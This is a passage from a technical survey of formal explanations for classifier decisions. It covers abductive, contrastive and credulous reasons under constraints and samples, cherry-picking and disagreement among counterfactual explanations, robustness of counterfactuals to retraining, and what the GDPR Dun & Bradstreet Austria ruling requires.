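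A smaller D contains fewer counterexamples, so sets that were sufficient stay sufficient and others may become so. It also contains fewer witnesses, so some credulous reasons may disappear and no new ones can appear. If only applicants with good grades pass the exam, twelve of the sixteen applicants remain possible, and the explanations change as follows.

| Applicant | Minimal credulous reasons before | Minimal credulous reasons after | Abductive explanations before | Abductive explanations after |
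|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackie (deny) | {(E, 1)} | {(E, 1), (G, 1)} | {(E, 0)} | {(E, 0)} and {(G, 0)} |
| Susan (admit) | {(E, 0)} and {(G, 0)} | {(E, 0)} | {(E, 1), (G, 1)} | {(E, 1)} |

The remaining credulous reasons are still credulous reasons in the original sense, so an explainer that returns only these satisfies Novelty and Weak Validity. Like the threshold explainer, it cannot satisfy Success for all classifiers if D excludes even one instance, because that instance could be the only possible witness. Success requires D to contain at least two classes.

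### Duality survives

The hitting-set duality between abductive and contrastive explanations holds relative to any D. The proof still works because it uses only x and the witnesses of credulous reasons, all of which belong to D. In the table, Jackie has one minimal reason, which changes E and G. Either feature alone hits it, so she has two abductive explanations.

*Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, 2025) proves the duality for datasets. Another special case is the duality within a given distance of x, which *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) also covers.

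### The link to the witness breaks

When every instance is allowed, every abductive explanation of a witness contains all the changes in a minimal credulous reason. This can fail when some instances are excluded. Suppose there are two binary features and D contains only 00, with class 0, and 11, with class 1. The only credulous reason against the class of 00 is {(f₁, 1), (f₂, 1)}, and its witness is 11. But {(f₁, 1)} alone guarantees class 1, because 11 is the only allowed instance that contains it, and the same is true of {(f₂, 1)}. These two sets are the only abductive explanations of the witness, and each leaves out one of the changes.

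The original proof replaces some of x's feature values with those of the witness. Here, that means applying {(f₁, 1)} to 00, which gives 10. By the proof's reasoning, 10 has class 1, so there is a smaller credulous reason than the one we started with. But 10 is not in D, so it cannot be a witness.

Ignatiev and colleagues construct the same kind of mixture in their proofs. They claim in one proposition that no subset of the changed features is an abductive explanation of the witness. The proposition should refer only to proper subsets, because in their own example a change to one feature is also the complete explanation of its witness. Even the corrected proposition fails for 00 and 11.

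The link holds whenever D contains every mixture of x and y. Limits on single features, such as an age between 0 and 120, don't affect it because they only shrink the features' domains. Constraints that connect features can break the link. For Jackie, the witness (1, 0, 1, 1) has the single abductive explanation {(E, 1)}, which omits the good grades. If we add the constraint to the solver, Ignatiev and colleagues' algorithm still correctly guarantees that a pass and good grades lead to admission. The grades are redundant in this guarantee because a pass implies them, but Jackie could not have passed without them.

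Relative to D, a sceptical reason also need not be credulous. Every allowed instance that contains {(f₁, 1)} has class 1, so this set is a sceptical reason against the class of 00, but it is not a credulous one because writing it over 00 gives the forbidden instance 10. This is also why removing x's literals from a global reason no longer always leaves a credulous reason. Every credulous reason can still be obtained this way, since it comes from a complete allowed instance.

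### Redundant explanations and coverage

Jackie's new abductive explanation {(G, 0)} is correct but adds little. Poor grades guarantee rejection only because nobody with poor grades passes the exam, and {(E, 0)} already explains the rejection of everyone who did not pass it. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2023) shows that constraints can produce an enormous number of such explanations.

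A version of their example has twenty tests and a summary feature that records whether the person passed at least ten. The classifier looks only at the summary. For someone who passed all twenty, the summary is an abductive explanation, but so is every set of ten passes. That makes 184,757 explanations, although the summary alone would be enough.

Their remedy uses the coverage of a set of literals, which is the set of allowed instances that contain it. They define three types of explanation:

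- A *coverage-based* explanation is a sufficient set of x's literals such that no other sufficient set of x's literals covers all the same instances and more.
- A *minimal* coverage-based explanation is one that has no other coverage-based explanation as a proper subset.
- *Preferred* coverage-based explanations are a selection from the minimal ones, with exactly one from each group that covers the same instances.

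For Jackie, {(G, 0)} covers four possible applicants and {(E, 0)} covers those four and four more, so only {(E, 0)} is a minimal coverage-based explanation. For Susan, {(E, 1)} and {(E, 1), (G, 1)} cover the same four applicants, and both are coverage-based explanations, but only {(E, 1)} is minimal. For the instance 11 in the two-instance example, {(f₁, 1)} and {(f₂, 1)} are both minimal and have the same coverage, so a preferred explainer returns only one of them. When there are no constraints, the minimal coverage-based explanations are the ordinary abductive ones.

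These explanations are harder to compute. To show that a sufficient set is not coverage-based, we need to find a rival with wider coverage and use a SAT solver to check that the rival is sufficient. Cooper and Amgoud prove that testing whether a set is coverage-based is complete for Π₂<sup>p</sup>, the class of questions for which a program may need a SAT solver even to verify a "no". To find a coverage-based explanation, their algorithm starts with any sufficient set and keeps replacing it with a rival until none exists. With n features, n such tests are enough, because each replacement shortens the list of x's literals that the current set implies, and this list has at most n entries. Finding a minimal or preferred explanation takes up to 2n further calls to a SAT solver.

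An explanation with wide coverage may cite features the classifier doesn't use. Suppose a second classifier counts the passes directly and ignores the summary. It gives every possible person the same class as the first classifier, so the summary is also the preferred explanation for its decisions, even though it never uses that feature. A definition based only on the classes of allowed instances can't distinguish the two classifiers.

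### Explanations from a sample can contradict each other

Someone who knows the subject has to supply constraints, whereas using a sample of instances with their classes requires neither that knowledge nor access to the model. Cooper and Amgoud treat the sample as if its rows were the only possible instances. With m rows and n features, checking whether a set is sufficient takes time proportional to mn. Their algorithms find an abductive explanation in time proportional to mn² and a coverage-based one in time proportional to m²n².

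The drawback is that explanations for different classes can clash. Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier (2023), in *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations*, give the example of a bank that explains one approval by an age of at most 45 and one refusal by a salary of at most 50K. A 30-year-old who earns 40K fits both explanations, so at least one must be wrong. They prove that an explainer restricted to minimal sufficient sets cannot both explain every instance and avoid all such clashes. Their method treats explanations as arguments that attack each other when they clash. Some versions avoid every clash but leave some instances unexplained.

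Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, prove the conflict with three rows: 01 with class 0, 10 with class 1, and 00 with class 2. An explanation of 01 must include (f₂, 1), because 00 has the same value of f₁ but a different class. The only minimal explanation of 01 is therefore {(f₂, 1)}, and by the same reasoning the only minimal explanation of 10 is {(f₁, 1)}. The unseen instance 11 contains both, so it would have to belong to classes 0 and 1 at once.

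An explainer that has to satisfy both Success and Coherence must therefore accept some superfluous literals. Amgoud and colleagues describe all the explainers that do this with explanations taken from the instance itself. Each one draws its explanations from what they call an envelope, a set of partial assignments with three properties:

- no two of them clash
- each is sufficient for the class of some row in the sample
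- every row contains at least one of them.

The explainer returns those members of the envelope that x contains. For every envelope, Amgoud and colleagues also construct a classifier that agrees with the original on the sample and for which all these explanations hold over the entire feature space. If an unseen instance contains a member of the envelope, this classifier assigns it the class that goes with that member. There is only one such class because the envelope has no clashes. Choosing an envelope therefore means guessing how untested inputs are classified.

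For example, the sample with only 00 and 11 has four largest possible envelopes, one for each way to classify the two unseen instances. All four contain the complete rows 00 and 11, but they differ in their shorter explanations.

| Guess for 01 | Guess for 10 | Shorter explanations of 00 | Shorter explanations of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | {(f₁, 0)}, {(f₂, 0)} | none |
| 0 | 1 | {(f₁, 0)} | {(f₁, 1)} |
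| 1 | 0 | {(f₂, 0)} | {(f₂, 1)} |
| 1 | 1 | none | {(f₁, 1)}, {(f₂, 1)} |

### Irrefutable and surrogate explainers

The *irrefutable explainer* avoids such a guess by collecting the sufficient sets for all rows and discarding every set that clashes with another. The remaining sets are those that all the largest envelopes share, much as a sceptical reasoner in nonmonotonic logic accepts only what belongs to every extension. A complete row never clashes with a sufficient set for another class, so every instance keeps at least itself as an explanation, and 00 and 11 keep only that one.

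The *surrogate explainer* uses a single guess throughout. It builds a simpler classifier that agrees with the original on every row, then explains that classifier over the whole feature space. A decision tree can always agree this way, by overfitting if necessary. A tree that tests f₁ gives the explanations {(f₁, 0)} and {(f₁, 1)}, while one that tests f₂ gives {(f₂, 0)} and {(f₂, 1)}.

Both explainers run in polynomial time, but they can give very different explanations. Amgoud and colleagues tried them on a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features and seven classes. With minimal explanations, the antelope is a mammal because it gives milk and the crow is a bird because it has feathers. These explanations conflict, since nothing in the definitions rules out a feathered animal that gives milk. The irrefutable explainer used 14 of the 16 features to explain the antelope, and dropping any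 one of the 14 would have made the explanation refutable. The surrogate tree explained the antelope by milk alone and the crow by feathers and no milk.

The short explanation is easier to read, but it is guaranteed only for the tree. Amgoud and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of surrogate is essentially arbitrary and that the surrogate may disagree with the real classifier outside the sample. They suggest that known constraints could resolve some clashes. If no animal can have feathers and give milk, the two minimal explanations never apply to the same animal. They would then satisfy Cooper and Amgoud's version of Coherence, which covers only possible instances. Explaining a mouse by its milk and an eagle by its eggs would still violate it, because the platypus produces both.

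### Contrastive explanations from a dataset

Clashes arise because whether a set is sufficient depends on unseen instances. A credulous reason does not depend on them if its witness is a row of the dataset, though a larger dataset may yield a smaller reason. Marques-Silva and colleagues therefore call contrastive explanations from a sample pessimistic and abductive ones optimistic.

In their example, x is 1111 with class 1. The sample has seven rows, of which four have class 0: 0000, 0010, 0011 and 0110. Comparing each of these with x gives the sets of changed features {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2} and {1, 4}. The last two are minimal. When the sample grows to all sixteen instances, the explanations change:

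| Rows in the sample | Contrastive explanations | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | {1, 2}, {1, 4} | {1}, {2, 4} |
| 16 | {2}, {1, 4} | {1, 2}, {2, 4} |

Changing features 1 and 2 to 0 still changes the class, but changing feature 2 alone is now known to be enough. The abductive explanation {1} was wrong, because in some of the new rows feature 1 is 1 and the class is 0.

A sample with m rows gives at most m contrastive explanations. Finding one takes time proportional to mn, and finding all of them by comparing the sets of changed features with one another takes time proportional to m²n. The number of abductive explanations can still be exponential, as it was for the decision tree with backup questions.

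Finding one abductive explanation also takes time proportional to mn, a factor of n less than Cooper and Amgoud's method. The algorithm is the usual deletion method with counters in place of a solver. Each contrastive explanation has a counter for how many of its features are still in the set. The algorithm drops a feature unless that would bring some counter to zero. For the seven-row sample, both counters start at 2. Dropping feature 1 lowers both to 1, so the algorithm must keep feature 2. It drops feature 3, which occurs in neither contrastive explanation, and keeps feature 4. The result is {2, 4}, whereas testing feature 1 last would give {1}.

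Deciding whether an abductive explanation with at most k features exists is NP-complete. This is still easier than the same question over the whole feature space, which is Σ₂<sup>p</sup>-hard for neural networks.

Marques-Silva and colleagues tested the algorithms on 30 datasets with 1,000 to over a million rows and 10 to 250 features, and averaged the times over ten instances per dataset. These are the longest averages for any dataset:

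| Task | Longest time in seconds |
|---|---|
| One contrastive explanation | 16.3 |
| All contrastive explanations | 31,176 |
| One abductive explanation | 71.3 |
| A smallest abductive explanation | 66.8 |
| 10,000 abductive explanations | 139.2 |

The times for abductive explanations don't include the search for all contrastive explanations, which the method runs first. That search took more than 250 seconds on only seven datasets, but it took over eight and a half hours on the slowest. The NP-complete task was no slower in practice than finding an arbitrary abductive explanation.

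These experiments explained the classes recorded in the datasets rather than a trained model's predictions. A credulous reason found this way describes the data, and a model that misclassifies the witness may not change its decision. Sampling the model's predictions avoids this problem, and the same algorithms apply.

The experiments also counted two values as the same only if they were exactly equal, which makes some explanations trivial when features are continuous. If no other applicant in the dataset earns exactly $20,137, that income is an abductive explanation on its own, whatever the bank's rule is. Dividing incomes into ranges helps if several applicants share each range. Preferring explanations with greater coverage also helps, because it rules out an explanation that covers only one row whenever another covers that row and others.

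## What a credulous reason tells the person who receives it

A person who receives a credulous reason learns one fact about one other instance. On a hot day with a friend who likes climbing (x₁), the outing classifier picks the beach. The credulous reason {mild} means that it would not have picked the beach for x₂, a mild day with the same friend. This doesn't show whether it would pick the beach on mild days with other friends. Someone who also knows that {mild} is a sceptical reason can rule out the beach for x₈ and x₉ too. The global necessary reason {hot} rules it out for all six instances that aren't hot.

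People may read more into an explanation than it contains. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) warns that counterfactual explanations often apply to only one data point, but people generalise them to unseen cases and may become overconfident. For example, someone told that skiing would have changed the decision on x₃ might conclude that skiers never go to the cinema, although they do on mild days.

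### Five types and five criteria

Amgoud and Cooper ask which of their five types suits people best. They start from research in cognitive science showing that people generally prefer short, concise explanations, and use five criteria:

- **Existence:** whether every decision has at least one explanation of this type.
- **Compactness:** whether one explanation can convey several possible changes.
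- **Size:** how many literals an explanation contains.
- **Number:** how many explanations a decision has.
- **Power of discrimination:** how well an explanation separates an instance or a class from others.

| Type | Always exists | Compact | Size | Number | Discriminating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | no | yes | shorter | fewer | yes |
| Sceptical necessary | no | yes | – | fewer | yes |
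| Global sufficient | yes | no | longer | more | yes |
| Sceptical sufficient | no | no | – | more | yes |
| Credulous sufficient | yes | no | – | more | less |

They compare size only for the two global types, hence the dashes. Their main argument is that a necessary reason is compact because it doesn't have to list the new values that would change the class. For x₁, the necessary reason {hot} replaces both {mild} and {freezing}. They conclude that necessary reasons, when they exist, "seem more compatible with human preferences" than sufficient ones.

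### Do necessary reasons suit people better?

The preference for short explanations is a general finding, and Amgoud and Cooper report no experiment that compares the five types. Their introduction also cites the psychologist Ruth Byrne, who argues that people affected by a decision often prefer explanations that show how to get a better outcome. This favours credulous reasons, because "you would have got the loan with an income of $35K" gives a rejected applicant a target, which "your income was $20K" does not.

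Amgoud and Cooper compare the single global necessary reason for x₁ with its eight global sufficient reasons, which makes the gap look larger than it is. Six of those eight are complete instances with a superfluous literal. If we count only minimal reasons, there is one necessary reason and two sufficient reasons.

When all features are binary, sceptical necessary reasons have no advantage in size or number over credulous ones, because the two types involve the same features. The advantage appears only when features have more than two values. Necessary reasons are then also harder to find, because every possible replacement has to change the class.

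For an income of $20K to be a necessary reason for a loan refusal, the bank would have to approve the same applicant at every other income, including $15K. More generally, if raising a feature's value never hurts an applicant, then lowering several values at once cannot turn a refusal into an approval. Any necessary reason for a refusal must therefore include a feature that is already at its lowest value. Many refused applicants will have no necessary reason.

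The criterion of discrimination also seems to treat the types of reason unequally. Amgoud and Cooper object that {freezing} is a credulous reason against the mountain for x₂ although x₄, another mountain instance, is also freezing. But the same objection applies to {mild}, a sceptical necessary reason for x₂, because x₄ isn't mild and its class is still the mountain. Both reasons hold only if the rest of x₂ stays the same.

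An experiment could settle some of this. Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, used a suitable design in four experiments. It measures how helpful people find an explanation separately from how well they can use it. Participants first saw a series of cases, each with the inputs to an AI system, its decision and an explanation, and judged how helpful the explanation was. They then saw new cases without decisions and predicted what the system would decide, for instance whether it would classify a person as over or under a limit.

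A test of the five types could give necessary reasons to one group and credulous reasons to another. The result might depend on the task. Necessary reasons usually cover more instances, which should help people predict new decisions, while credulous reasons contain new values, which should help people choose a change that works.

### Whoever explains can choose

A decision usually has many credulous reasons, and the person affected normally sees only a few of them. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender who tells a rejected woman that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, and she gets the loan when she reapplies two years later. But she would also have got it the first time if she had been a man. The lender had said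 it preferred explanations with fewer changes, but it went against that preference to hide the role of gender. The withheld reason changes only a protected feature, so it would have proved that the decision was biased in Darwiche and Hirth's sense.

Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it does not come first in the ranking the provider is supposed to be using. A provider can get around this by choosing the ranking last. In another of their examples, the applicant is a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary contract. Two of the changes that would get her the loan are:

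| Change | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income €28,000, male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income €26,000, permanent contract, age 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

The first change ranks higher if we count features, and the second ranks higher if we measure distance after rescaling income and age to run from 0 to 1. A provider who wants to avoid mentioning gender can report the second and say that distance was always the criterion. Amgoud and Cooper's axioms don't prevent this, because any non-empty selection of credulous reasons is the top of some faithful ranking.

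An auditor may miss the manipulation even with the full code. Hinns and colleagues simulated a provider who used DiCE with ten random seeds on Adult, a dataset about people's incomes, and secretly avoided changes to sex, relationship and marital status. When the provider claimed to minimise distance, ten explanations were enough to expose the deception. When the provider claimed to minimise the number of changed features, the first ten explanations looked fine, and only eight of the first hundred were worse than an available alternative.

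Random variation makes detection harder still. In 25 of 100 paired runs with different seeds, the version that avoided sensitive features changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted version. An auditor who sees only these averages therefore can't reliably tell which version produced them. Hinns and colleagues recommend fixing and standardising the procedure in advance instead of relying on later detection.

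### How much the methods disagree

A provider can also choose between methods. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst Counterfactual Explanations*, ran ten counterfactual algorithms on 40 tabular datasets. For each dataset they trained a random forest and a neural network and explained 200 predictions from each model. They asked how many features a dishonest provider could keep out of an explanation, or add to it, just by choosing the algorithm.

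On average, the provider could keep out 99.6% of the features and include 62.1% for the random forests and 63.3% for the neural networks. The first figure is high partly because short explanations leave out most features anyway. One of the ten algorithms, a version of NICE that aims for few changes, left out about 86% for the neural networks on its own. The 99.6% figure also counts features that had no influence on the decision.

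A feature is easy to hide because, by the hitting-set duality, a provider can avoid mentioning it unless its value alone guarantees the decision. A lender could rely heavily on gender and still give every refused woman a reason that doesn't mention it, as long as some women get loans and the lender can change all of the applicant's other features in the explanation.

Disagreement between explanations can also help the recipient. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) notes that several explanations help data scientists debug their own models, and can benefit loan applicants who see more than one. The danger arises when a provider whose interests differ from the applicant's shows only one.

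### Reasons that expire

A credulous reason describes one classifier, and companies often retrain their classifiers. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, give the example of an applicant who learns that a salary of £55K would have been enough for a loan. She gets the raise, but the lender has retrained the model on new data, and £55K may no longer be enough.

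In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) measured how often this happens. They trained five small neural networks on each of four datasets, generated counterfactuals for the unfavourable predictions, and tested the same counterfactuals on 200 changed versions of each network. There were eight kinds of change, including new training data, a different random starting point, a different architecture and small shifts in the parameters. The table shows the share of initially valid counterfactuals that remained valid, averaged over all eight kinds. The last column gives the average size of the counterfactuals' changes to the features for HELOC, a credit dataset, in units of each feature's typical variation.

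| Method | Breast cancer | Diabetes | Wine quality | HELOC | Size of change (HELOC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 67.8% | 58.6% | 60.2% | 52.1% | 0.44 |
| Nearest favourable training case | 94.8% | 85.9% | 82.0% | 83.1% | 0.86 |
| RNCE | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.9% | 99.2% | 0.95 |
| RobX, balanced setting | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.96 |

The models changed much less than these failures suggest. Retraining on a resampled dataset altered only 4.9% of test predictions on average, and the other kinds of change altered fewer. The method of Wachter and colleagues fails so often because it looks for small changes, which tend to end just across the boundary between the classes, where a slight shift in the boundary can undo them. RobX tests random points around a candidate and, if the model's scores there are too low or too variable, moves the candidate towards a favourable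 training case. Its counterfactuals last longer, but on HELOC they require people to change more than twice as much.

A guarantee against one kind of change may offer little protection against another. The APΔS method has a probabilistic guarantee against small random shifts in a model's parameters. On the breast cancer data, 94% of its counterfactuals remained valid after such shifts, but only 11% did after the model was retrained from a different random starting point. The benchmark covers only small networks and tables of numbers, so these rates may not hold for other models.

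No counterfactual can stay valid under every change of classifier, because a new classifier can assign its witness to the original class. In *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change*, Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski (2024) therefore require only that a counterfactual keep its class with probability at least δ when we draw the new model at random from a specified set. They call this δ-robustness. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*, Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022) aim only for robustness to routine retraining and minor adjustments, because an old explanation perhaps ought to fail if the data have shifted drastically.

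### Filters and what they remove

Amgoud and Cooper treat such requirements as ways to select among credulous reasons. Besides minimality, similarity to x and plausibility, the properties they list include:

- **Actionability:** the person can change the features concerned.

- **Causality:** the changes respect known causal relations between features.
- **Fairness:** the explanation doesn't refer to protected features.
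- **Diversity:** the chosen explanations differ from one another.
- **Stability:** similar instances get similar explanations.

They mention "robustness" as another name for stability, which is different from surviving a change of model. The filters only remove reasons, so any reason that passes them is still a credulous reason, but sometimes none pass.

A person has no actionable reason if and only if the features they cannot change already guarantee the decision. For example, if the college allows only one attempt at the entrance exam, Jackie has no actionable reason against her rejection. Her abductive explanation, {(E, 0)}, is then more useful, because she can learn from it that better grades would not help.

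Requiring plausibility rules out some odd suggestions. In Brughmans and colleagues' study, a model predicted that a 26-year-old widow earned less than $50,000, and an algorithm called SEDC proposed a counterfactual person who was 39, male and a "wife". Avoiding such combinations usually means changing more features. For the neural networks, the version of NICE designed for plausibility changed 30% of the features on average, compared with 14% for the version designed to change few features.

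The fairness filter can hide discrimination. If a lender discriminates against women, a reason that mentions gender is the evidence, and the filter removes it. Filtering for actionability has the same effect whenever gender counts as something the applicant cannot change. An applicant who wants to know what to do next may be glad not to see such reasons, but one who wants to challenge the decision needs them.

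Changing an actionable feature may change other features too. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, stress the gap between features in a model and actions in the real world. An applicant who raises her income by changing jobs also resets her years with the current employer. She then no longer matches the witness of her credulous reason, and the bank may turn her down again. A sceptical reason would still hold, and so would a conjunctive counterfactual explanation as long as the job change doesn't affect its supporting features.

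### What European law asks for

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her automatically as not creditworthy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to such automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union explains what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

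The agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. According to the judgment, the Vienna court that referred the case may decide that, for profiling like this, it is sufficient to tell the woman "the extent to which a variation in the personal data" would have led to a different result. The formal ruling at the end of the judgment doesn't repeat this remark.

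Of the five types, the credulous sufficient reason fits these words best. It describes a change to the person's data that, with everything else unchanged, would have led to a different result. The wording doesn't require the change to work for other people, as a sceptical reason does, or every replacement to work, as a necessary reason does. But "the extent" suggests that the person should learn how far her data would have had to change, so a credulous reason with unnecessary or needlessly large changes would be a poor answer. A nearest counterfactual or a range of values for each feature seems closer to what the judges had in mind.

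Under the judgment, the person must also be able to understand which of her data the agency used. One credulous reason would probably not meet this part of the standard, because it can leave out features that mattered and, if it isn't minimal, include features that didn't. All the contrastive explanations together would come closer, because they contain exactly the features that occur in at least one abductive explanation.

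The right is mainly meant to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. The judgment does not limit the variations to things a person can change, so a reason based on sex or age could count, and might be the best basis for a challenge.

The explanation also has to describe the procedure the agency actually used. According to the Vienna court, there were clear signs that the agency's information was wrong, because it showed the woman as having very good credit when she had actually been assessed as unable to pay €10 a month. The Court of Justice held that the agency must explain the difference if this is established. A credulous reason taken from a surrogate model or a dataset would therefore need to be checked against the classifier that made the decision.
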